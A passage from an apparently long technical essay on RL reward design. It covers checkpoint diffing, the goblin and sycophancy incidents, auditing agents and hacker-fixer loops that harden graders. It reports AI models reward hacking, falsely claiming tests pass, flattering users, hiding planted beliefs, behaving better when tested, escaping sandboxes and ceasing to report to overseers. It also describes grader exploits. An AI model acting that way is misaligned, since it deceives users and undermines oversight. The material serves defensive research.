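| Reformats a saved file | Large penalty | Almost none | None |
| Deletes two tests that already failed | Small penalty | Almost none | None |
| Changes a setting for the whole team | Small penalty | Almost none, if saved | Only if a test covers it |
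| Reports falsely that all tests pass | None | None | None |
| Flatters the user about a poor design | None | None | None |

None of the measures covers the last two actions, because they change no files. Adding the agent's messages to the state wouldn't be enough, because an honest report differs from silence as much as a false one does. The penalty would discourage both and might teach the agent to report less.

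A better measure would include effects on the user. Someone who wrongly believes that all the tests pass won't restore the deleted ones, so the false report makes a future task harder. A designer could simulate a user who relies on the report and check whether that user can still find the problem. This would extend the future-task approach to honesty, at least for facts that affect later work. It would be less useful for tone, since a flattered user may complete every later task equally well. A designer who builds such a test has also already thought of misleading reports, so they are no longer an unlisted harm. The experiments described here didn't involve messages to a user, so this weakness is inferred from how the measures work and hasn't been tested directly.

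One common penalty does respond to changes in wording. The term that keeps a policy close to a reference model compares the probabilities the two models give to the same text, so a shift toward flattery raises it even if no file changes. But because the reference is a fixed earlier model, the term penalizes wanted improvements as well as unwanted drift. It also depends on how unusual a sentence is for the reference model, not on how much harm the sentence does. If the reference model already tends to end its reports with "all tests pass", the policy gets almost no penalty for writing that when it is false.

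## Comparing checkpoints to find behavior that changed unasked

The penalty that keeps a policy close to a reference model measures how far the policy has moved, but not which behaviors have changed. Designers can look for those changes by comparing two checkpoints of a policy they have already trained and describing how the two behave differently. This description, called a behavioral diff, can cover tone and honesty as well as edited files, and designers don't have to list the possible changes in advance.

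### From an old run to the next reward

The simplest comparison starts from a measurement. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioral shift as a change in a chosen metric that exceeds a threshold:

|B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)| > ε

Here Mₜ is checkpoint t, B is a metric such as the share of rollouts that edit unrelated files, and ε is the smallest change that would matter in practice. This only works for behaviors that somebody has thought to measure. Researchers use the term model diffing for methods that search for differences without a list. A designer could use them as follows:

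1. Choose two checkpoints from an earlier run or a short pilot, such as the starting policy and a late checkpoint.
2. Give both the same prompts. For a coding agent, this means the same bugs in identical copies of the same projects.
3. Generate hypotheses of the form "the later checkpoint does X more often".
4. Test each hypothesis on fresh prompts that played no part in generating it.
5. Decide what to do about each confirmed difference before the next run.

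The fourth step matters because a search through thousands of responses will turn up some patterns by chance. Suppose a judge marks which checkpoint shows more of a behavior on each of 100 fresh prompts. If the checkpoints don't differ in that behavior, the judge will still pick the later one at least 60 times in about 3% of tests. A designer who tests 50 false hypotheses by that standard should expect to confirm one or two.

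Checkpoints also vary from one to the next. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) tracked scores on a 19-item coding test across two reinforcement learning runs. These were among the project's more stable runs, but scores still ranged from 14 to at least 18 and fluctuated between nearby checkpoints. A difference between two checkpoints may be temporary, so it is safer to compare several from each end of the run.

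In the fifth step, the right response depends on why the behavior changed. If an existing reward term favors an unwanted habit, the designer can correct or remove that term. If the behavior drifted, a small new reward may be enough. If a quality was lost in exchange for a higher score, the designer has to decide how much of the score to give up to restore it. Some changes need no action, and others are worth monitoring without adding a reward. Once a metric becomes part of the reward, it is no longer an independent check, so the designer should keep a separate test for the same behavior.

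A diff describes training that has already happened, so it helps predict the next run only to the extent that the next run resembles the old one. A new reward, a larger model or a different mix of tasks weakens the inference. So does longer training, because a pilot that stops at step 100 can't show a behavior that first appears at step 500. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, changing the order of tasks changed when hacking began, which suggests that even small differences in setup can matter.

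### Reading the outputs

The most direct method is to have a language model read what both checkpoints write. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, and had a language model list the differences between each pair of responses. They then grouped similar differences, had a model summarize each group as one hypothesis, and assigned each behavior to whichever model showed it more often.

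They tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. A judge model decided whether each behavior applied more to one response, more to the other, or to neither. Two numbers summarize the results:

frequency = prompts where the behavior applies / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it applies to the predicted model / prompts where it applies

Keeping accuracy and frequency separate distinguishes a rare but reliable difference from a common but weak one. In one test, the researchers compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method generated the hypothesis that the copy gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, which had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. The method also detected that the copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against the original model's 496.

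In a second test, the researchers used a model trained to assume that its user is female. Neither this method nor the alternative they tried detected the assumption. Both instead picked up side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers then found that few WildChat prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and it rarely did so even on those.

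The alternative method runs the responses through a third model. A sparse autoencoder breaks that model's internal activity into features that often match recognizable concepts, and records which features each response activates. Features that are more active on one model's responses become hypotheses about how the models differ. The two methods had similar accuracy but described changes differently. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model described the newer version as using tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method identified more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented.

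Reading outputs works poorly for rare behavior. If a checkpoint does something in a fraction p of its responses, the chance that n responses contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behavior that appears in 1 of every 1,000 responses on average, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, and if the sample contains only one example, that example is unlikely to form a group. A designer worried about rare disasters therefore needs either many more rollouts or prompts that make the behavior more likely.

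### Comparing token probabilities

A model may become more likely to write something without becoming likely enough to write it in a small sample. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes in logits, the scores that a model assigns to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For token v after text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_new(x) − ℓᵛ_old(x)

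where ℓᵛ is each model's logit for v. The method works as follows:

1. Run both models on 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and record their logits at the first 30 positions of each.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in the lists and keep the 100 most frequent.

Neither model has to generate anything, and the input text doesn't have to relate to the change. The method needs access to logits and is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer. A developer comparing its own checkpoints normally has logit access and a shared tokenizer.

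The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, such as that they favor recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another belief. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without that list would still have to work out what the model does with "chocolate". In separate tests, an AI agent that could question both models identified the subject of the fine-tuning better when it also had the tokens from Diff Mining.

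The choice of text affected the results. Spanish and multilingual passages revealed tokens for colors, which matched a false belief about Spanish answers. Grade-school math problems revealed a false belief about writing probabilities as odds. The researchers also grouped tokens that rose together. For a model trained on invented facts about cakes and code comments, this separated the two subjects and produced another group made up almost entirely of capital letters. The capitals came from headings in the training documents, so the method had picked up a side effect of how the researchers wrote the data.

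In reinforcement learning, token probabilities reveal changes in wording more easily than changes in behavior. If the coding agent has become more likely to write "all tests pass", the probabilities of the relevant tokens may rise. A habit of deleting failing tests can only show up where there are failing tests, which random web text doesn't supply. Designers could compare checkpoints on saved rollouts instead, though Kocher and colleagues didn't test this.

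A simpler use of the same probabilities is to find out when a policy changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends regularly logging the divergence between two models' predictions during training, along with measures of internal change. These measurements add about 9% overhead to a run. The curves can help a designer choose which checkpoints to compare, but they don't describe the new behavior.

### Looking inside the model

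The third source of signal is a model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, recorded the activations of an original model and a fine-tuned copy on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then averaged the difference between them at the middle layer. To interpret this average difference, they translated it into related words. They also used steering, which meant adding the difference to the model's activations while it wrote and seeing what it wrote about. When they steered a model trained on false facts about baking, it answered a request for a joke with text about a cake-baking method.

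They tested this on 33 models with known changes. An AI agent that received the results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the training, or noticed the bad advice, for 91% of the 33. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, break the difference into separate features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models and rebuilds each model's activations from it. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes, because they use their limited features on what the models have in common. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and adds a penalty during its own training:

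L = ‖(b − a) − (W_new − W_old)z‖²

Here a and b are the old and new models' activations, z is the strength of the reserved features, and the two W matrices turn features back into activations. The penalty is small when the reserved features account for the change from a to b.

The researchers ranked these features by how much more one model used them than the other, then tested the top three by steering. They found features that controlled the planted behavior in all ten fine-tuned models, while the best earlier crosscoder succeeded on six. When they compared two identical models, every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal use, so the method produced no false difference.

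In models trained on harmful advice, it found a feature that controlled the advice, which was the planted change, and also one that controlled refusals. Strengthening the refusal feature made the models refuse harmless questions, while weakening it made them comply with dangerous requests. The training had apparently altered the mechanism behind refusals, although nothing in it concerned them.

A feature that appears in only one model may not represent a new concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that training can rotate the direction that represents an existing concept, and current methods can't distinguish this from a new concept. Steering helps establish that a feature affects behavior, but not that it is new.

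| Signal | What it needs | What it produces | Main test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Responses to shared prompts | Descriptions of behavior | Found risky advice, missed a hidden assumption about users |
| Token probabilities | Logits on shared text | A list of tokens | Found traces of at least a third of 52 planted beliefs |
| Average activation difference | Activations on shared text | Related words and steered text | Helped an agent identify 91% of 33 planted changes |
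| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations on about 200 million tokens | Features that can be strengthened or weakened | Found all 10 planted changes |

### Planted changes and real training runs

Nearly all of these results come from narrow fine-tunes, in which researchers train a model on one subject so that they know what the comparison should find. Minder and colleagues argue that such narrow training makes detection unrealistically easy. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can improve by favoring cakes even on unrelated text. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, none of their agents could reliably identify the subject. Broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no detectable traces. Diff Mining did better than the activation method on mixed data, but Kocher and colleagues tested it only up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning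 data.

Reinforcement learning usually covers many tasks, and nobody plants a known change. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a real run by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with Group Relative Policy Optimization. They fitted one sparse autoencoder to the pooled activations of the starting model and all the later checkpoints. This kept each feature's meaning fixed, so they could measure its drift as

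Δf = āf(T) − āf(0)

where āf(t) is the average activation of feature f at checkpoint t, and T is the last one.

Across 13 checkpoints, most of the change involved about ten features. Features for arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas grew, while those for the people, objects and units in a problem weakened. The grader required answers in a particular format, and the model had mainly learned to supply it. Steering the starting model toward the features that had grown raised its score under the strict format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored.

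About 86% of the growth in these features took place within the first 50 steps. Another 2,000 steps improved the mathematics itself, raising format-free accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. A diff of a short pilot would therefore have captured the formatting but little of what came later. Averages also hide rare behavior, since a feature active in one rollout out of 1,000 barely changes its mean.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much larger model with 235 billion parameters. It learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. The reward was mostly for gaining territory, with a small bonus for each message sent in certain phases. The training cost about $30,000. The researchers analyzed 900 games from 25 training steps of a successful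 run, using three kinds of hypotheses:

- **Single features:** a sparse autoencoder on another model tagged the transcripts, and the researchers looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training.
- **Grouped features:** a language model combined related features into one description.
- **Summaries:** one language model condensed each game and each training step, and another proposed changes from the summaries.

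To test a hypothesis, they showed a judge model one 250-token passage from the first five steps and one from the last five, and asked which came earlier. A useful hypothesis should improve the judge's answers, and 90% of the grouped features did so significantly, compared with 45% of the single features and 21% of the summaries. The confirmed changes included how often the model corrected itself, asked other players questions, and spoke as Napoleon with royal titles. The analysis also exposed bugs in the environment and a case in which rewarded behavior had spread to similar actions that earned no reward.

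Three developers of the environment rated the summaries the most helpful hypotheses and the easiest to apply, even though they did worst in the test. The test may have underrated them, because a 250-token passage can't show a strategy that unfolds over a game of about 50,000 tokens. But a second study with people also found most of the language model's hypotheses unusable, and some that looked helpful may have made people's understanding worse. A plausible description therefore needs testing before it becomes the basis for a new reward term. The results also come from one successful run, so a repeat could produce different habits.

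### A reward for playfulness and a rise in goblins

In OpenAI's goblin case, a behavioral diff led back to a particular reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few odd mentions of creatures asked that the check include "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise didn't look especially alarming, partly because a single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless.

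GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and a second investigation found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference but not why use of the words kept growing from one model to the next.

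OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This is the covariance between reward and feature described earlier, measured within each task so that differences in subject matter couldn't account for it. The designers had wanted the model to be playful, and training accidentally rewarded one way of expressing playfulness.

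The habit also spread beyond the condition that earned the reward. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but tracked the words over training both with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Later training could spread the habit further, because developers sometimes use a model's own outputs as examples for fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

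OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the comparison came too late for it and could only help the model after it. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

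An automated comparison on ordinary prompts might not have found the problem sooner. A very rare word is still very rare after a 175% increase, so it might not appear in 1,000 responses. Token probabilities might have revealed the rise earlier, as they did for "chocolate", but nobody has reported trying this for "goblin". The evidence for the cause is strong but not conclusive, because OpenAI doesn't describe a repeat run that removed the reward and kept everything else the same.

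### Reports to human overseers in Avalon-M1

The loss of a useful behavior can be harder to notice than a strange new word. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists all running on the same policy. Every agent shared one reward based on the group's results. The researchers also looked for reward hacks in their environments and repaired them. They then tested ten checkpoints between steps 50 and 200 on three scenarios that were not part of training, running each scenario 30 times per checkpoint.

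In the takeover scenario, agents could revoke a human committee's control or report a concern to an independent inspector. In the cyberattack scenario, agents faced pressure from other agents to join an attack to pass an impossible test, and they could alert the people running the evaluation. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report and whether to tell a regulator.

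| Training step | Takeover: runs with a report | Cyberattack: runs with a report | Whistleblowing: engineers who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 77% | 68% |
| 165–170 | At most 7% | 0–3% | 36–38% |
| 190 | At most 7% | 0% | 68% |
| 200 | At most 7% | 0% | 53% |

The agents continued to refuse the harmful acts themselves. None revoked the committee's control or joined the attack, and at every checkpoint at least 99% of engineers refused to sign. A safety test that measured only refusals would have found no change. In most cases the agents still recognized the problem. When reasoning in the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the evaluators in at least 97% of runs through step 180, but this fell to 70% at step 200.

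The whistleblowing results show why two checkpoints aren't enough. Comparing steps 50 and 170 would suggest that training had nearly halved reporting, while comparing steps 50 and 190 would show no change. Over the whole run, the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. The shared reward depended on results within the organization, so contacting an outsider earned nothing. They point out that their experiments don't isolate this cause. Missing reward also can't be the full explanation, because reporting to the regulator recovered even though it was unrewarded too. They had no matching single-agent run, which would have helped show whether the shared reward mattered. In the last three checkpoints of the cyberattack scenario, the agents applying pressure also ran on a different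 checkpoint than before, but reporting had almost disappeared by then.

The researchers plan to try rewarding external reports. As with DeepSeek's language reward, the effect on task scores would help show whether reporting had drifted or been sacrificed for higher scores. A designer would also need to count false alarms, because rewarding every report could teach agents to send needless ones.

This comparison used chosen measures rather than an open search. Somebody had already decided reporting to humans was worth testing, and general prompts would probably not have revealed the decline.

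### Good metrics and a model that felt wrong

Even when people notice a change, they may trust their measurements more than what they noticed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began to withdraw three days after releasing it. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

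The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but those tests couldn't show the effect of combining them. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's written specification discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no evaluation for it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

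The testers had in effect produced a behavioral diff by using the new model and comparing its behavior with what they expected. But OpenAI didn't turn "slightly off" into a hypothesis and test it. For example, it could have given both versions the same flawed business plans and counted how often each praised them.

The user metrics were also a poor check on this reward because OpenAI's live comparisons included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If training teaches a model to please the people who rate it, its ratings should rise whether or not its answers improve, so a useful check has to measure something that the reward doesn't.

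OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to people's impressions from using the model. These changes address the release decision, but to help with the next training run, designers would also have to revise the reward based on the finding.

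### Choosing prompts and deciding what matters

A diff can only find changes that its prompts bring out. WildChat conversations seldom brought out the assumption about gender held by the model in Kempf and colleagues' test, and English text didn't expose a false belief about Spanish answers. For the coding agent, tasks in which every test already passes can't reveal a habit of deleting failing tests. The designer has to guess where trouble might occur and include projects with broken tests, shared settings and unsaved work. The lists of hazards and obstacles from requirements engineering are a good source of such tasks. Inspecting activations reduces the dependence on prompts but doesn't remove it, because a feature has to be active on some text before anyone can measure it.

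Comparing checkpoints also misses faults that both checkpoints share. If the starting policy already claims to have read files it never opened, and training doesn't change this behavior, the comparison won't reveal it. The designer also needs to compare the policy's behavior with what users want.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In the Gemini comparison, the share of answers with tables rose about twentyfold, a change many users would welcome or ignore. The financial model gave harmful advice on only 3.4% of prompts. Kempf and colleagues had language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, but how interesting a change is doesn't show how harmful it is. The users, maintainers and server operators who helped to write the requirements can better judge which changes matter. A maintainer may not care that the agent's reports have become longer, but would want to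 know that it deleted unsaved work in two rollouts out of 1,000 when the earlier checkpoint never did.

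## Red-teaming early policies and graders before training

Besides comparing checkpoints, a designer can test the starting policy and the grader directly. In a behavioral audit, the designer puts the policy into varied situations and examines what it does when no reward is at stake. To attack the grader, the designer asks a capable model to try to earn the reward without doing the task.

### Auditing agents

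To find out whether a model would hide a mistake, researchers used to build a scenario by hand, run the model in it and read the results. Auditing agents are models that do most of this work. A widely used one is Petri, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute. An audit has four steps:

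1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation and the behavior to look for.
2. An auditor model plans a scenario and talks to the target, the model under test. It plays the user, writes the target's instructions, and makes up tools and their results.
3. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model scores each conversation for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, so that the researcher can read the most worrying ones first.

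For the date-parsing agent, a seed could describe a project in which two unrelated tests already fail and an impatient user wants everything to pass. The audit would show whether the target deletes the tests and whether it reports doing so.

In Petri's first large trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and found cases of deception, resistance to oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some targets working as agents inside fictional companies also tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic had seen this before, but Petri made it easy to change one detail at a time. Targets reported less often when they had less autonomy, when the company's leaders weren't involved and when the wrongdoing was milder. Some still tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, a failure that a designer probably wouldn't have listed in advance.

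### What the audits missed

An audit depends heavily on its seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds and ran each with two auditors, for 362 conversations per target. An audit of that size will usually miss a behavior that appears in one in 1,000 conversations.

Many models also recognize tests and may behave better during them. To make the scenarios more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible steps. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47%. But the new scenarios hid the opportunity to misbehave among ordinary material, and some targets never noticed it. A target may therefore score better on a more realistic audit only because it missed that opportunity.

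The most serious known miss came in 2026, when Claude models broke into real companies' systems during four cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Petri has been part of Anthropic's assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, yet Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it later simulated one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

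Broad audits can also miss the effects of bad training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 real environments with known exploits. In simulations, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the same model could look largely normal on broad safety evaluations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how much auditing agents miss, using 56 models built with hidden behaviors that they don't reveal when asked. Each of these audits has a known answer to look for, which a designer auditing a new policy doesn't have.

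Most published audits examine finished models. An audit of an early policy can reveal habits it already has, but not behavior that depends on skills it has yet to learn.

### How the hacker-fixer loop works

Attacks on a grader have a clearer goal, because the attacker succeeds when it gets the reward without doing the work. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first asked three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work without solving them. The models could see each task but not its grader, and they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Their methods included reading answers from unprotected files, replacing system programs with imitations, and writing the expected output directly. Many tasks had several independent weaknesses, so fixing one left others open.

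*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) are hackable. Both papers report 3,632 hacking rollouts and 238 hackable tasks in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. On the remaining benchmarks, however, the earlier paper reports 85 hackable tasks and the later one reports 171.

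To repair such graders, Zhong and colleagues use three models, which they call the hacker, the fixer and the solver. Before the loop begins, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers exclude any task it can't solve. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Attack.** The hacker makes up to three attempts to earn the full reward without solving the task. Later attempts can use the records of earlier failures.
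2. **Patch.** The fixer studies a successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to reject it. If the fixer decides that the attempt was an honest solution, it leaves the grader alone.
3. **Check.** The solver tries to complete the task honestly under the patched grader. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the patch is dropped and the fixer gets the record of what went wrong.

The attacks in the next round target the new grader. The loop stops when all three attacks in a round fail or when it reaches its limit, normally ten rounds.

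The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that earn the reward without doing the task. A grader that rejects everything has a rate of zero, so the loop needs the third step.

To find more exploits, the researchers let the hacker read the grader's code and let tasks that use the same grading code share patches.

### One shared grader and 77 varied tasks

The loop worked much better on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, than on Terminal Bench, which covers many kinds of command-line work. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro received descriptions of exploits that others had already published.

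| Share that passed the grader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks with known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, unaided attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks with known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, unaided attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench tasks in the study all use the same grader, so a patch found on one task can protect the rest. This let the researchers run their tests on a single task, whose final grader contained patches from 13 other tasks. Patches transfer less well between the 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which have more varied graders. Some of those tasks can't be graded reliably. For example, one asks the agent to erase a file securely, but from inside the sandbox the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

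The KernelBench grader needed an extra repair after the loop finished. To save compute, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver. That solution didn't use the standard method for loading custom code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. As a result, the final grader rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers then had the fixer relax two defenses, which restored the honest pass rates to 98% and 92% without letting any of the test attacks through.

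The same relaxation had a very different effect on the grader from round 5. Before the change, that grader passed only 5% of attacks with known exploits, but it also passed no honest attempts. Afterwards, it passed 98% of honest attempts and 41% of the attacks, so most of its apparent strength had come from rejecting almost every attempt, honest or not.

The stopping rule could end the loop too early or too late. In a version where the hacker couldn't read the grader and tasks didn't share patches, the loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker found no more exploits. Gemini 3.1 Pro could still pass with 52% of known exploits and 20% of unaided attacks, and Claude Opus 4.7's unaided attacks succeeded 61% of the time, the same as before the patches. In the full version, the hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, although the test attacks had stopped working by round 8.

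### Hardening graders against stronger models

A designer who starts a long run needs a grader that can withstand a more capable policy than any available today. Zeng and colleagues test a version of this problem by using a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to protect Terminal Bench graders against stronger ones. They made three main changes to the loop:

- The grader runs in its own sandbox and receives only the files that the task should produce. The agent can no longer tamper with the grader directly, and the fixer can narrow the list of files further.
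- Every patch faces a review of whether it changes what the task requires, a replay of known honest solutions, and a new attempt by a solver that hasn't seen the grader or the reference solution.
- Three failed attacks end the loop only if it has already accepted a repair and no earlier attempt by the hacker on the current version has earned the reward. The limit is 15 rounds.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, with three attempts of each kind per task.

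| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original | Separate sandbox only | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided attacks | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks that could read the grader | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the grader blocked most of the published exploits but did little to stop an attacker that could read the grading code. The repairs then reduced that attacker's success by a third and cost an average of about $1.45 per task in model fees. Opus 5 still succeeded at least once on 71.6% of the tasks when it could read the grader.

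Repeated rounds of attack and repair found weaknesses that a single batch of attacks did not. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and then made one repair, using the same checks on patches, the attacker that could read the grader still succeeded 83.3% of the time. Some exploits become worthwhile only after a patch blocks an easier one. On one graphics task, the hacker first tampered with the reference answers. After several repairs, it submitted a program that gave correct results only during the correctness check, and later one that reused a single correct answer whenever the grader repeated its timing test.

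It also mattered that the weaker hacker could read the grader. When it could not, the finished graders let through 91.2% of the attacks Opus 5 made after reading them. Without the checks on patches, the graders let through 57.5% of these attacks, fewer than with the full method, but they passed only 71.2% of honest attempts.

The follow-up also qualifies the earlier success on KernelBench. Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 of its tasks with another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and again reduced unaided attacks by Opus 5 to zero. But when Opus 5 could read the grader, 81.1% of its attacks still succeeded.

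The higher figures are a useful warning about what a policy might discover over a long run. A policy in training usually can't read its grader, so the unaided figures may seem more relevant, but it makes many graded attempts, and each reward gives it some information about what the grader accepts. Neither study trained a policy on the hardened tasks to test this.

### Wrong fixes in training environments

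Both hacker-fixer studies use a model to decide whether an attempt was a hack. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked more directly by running the code. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan compared each passing patch with the project's real fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs.

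On 11 tasks, or 22.4%, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. The study's first version, from June 2026, reported 28.6%, but on three of those tasks the supposed exploit turned out to be the real fix. A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged 57.8% over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the real fix. Without those lines, the newer model's rate was 32.0%.

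A patch can also differ from the real fix and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one.

Rajan then examined rollouts that developers had used to fine-tune a coding model. The developers had kept each rollout because its patch passed the tests, and nobody had asked the agent to cheat. Of 873 patches that differed from the real fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case the bug report described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these handled only the exact input in the test, and another removed security checks from a login service.

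Repairs were harder to verify than exploits. A model wrote tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of the tests with a clear result also failed on the correct fix. In one trial, a model judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Developers have found similar faults in their own environments. During a freeze on changes in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. The figure therefore doesn't show how many tasks were hackable. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings and left flawed environments in use.

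### Attacking a learned reward model

When the reward comes from a model that has learned to predict human preferences, no short piece of grading code exists to patch. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an attacker instead of instructing one. They keep the reward model fixed while two other models compete. The Hacker, a language model, learns through reinforcement learning to maximize

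R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y) − β · KL

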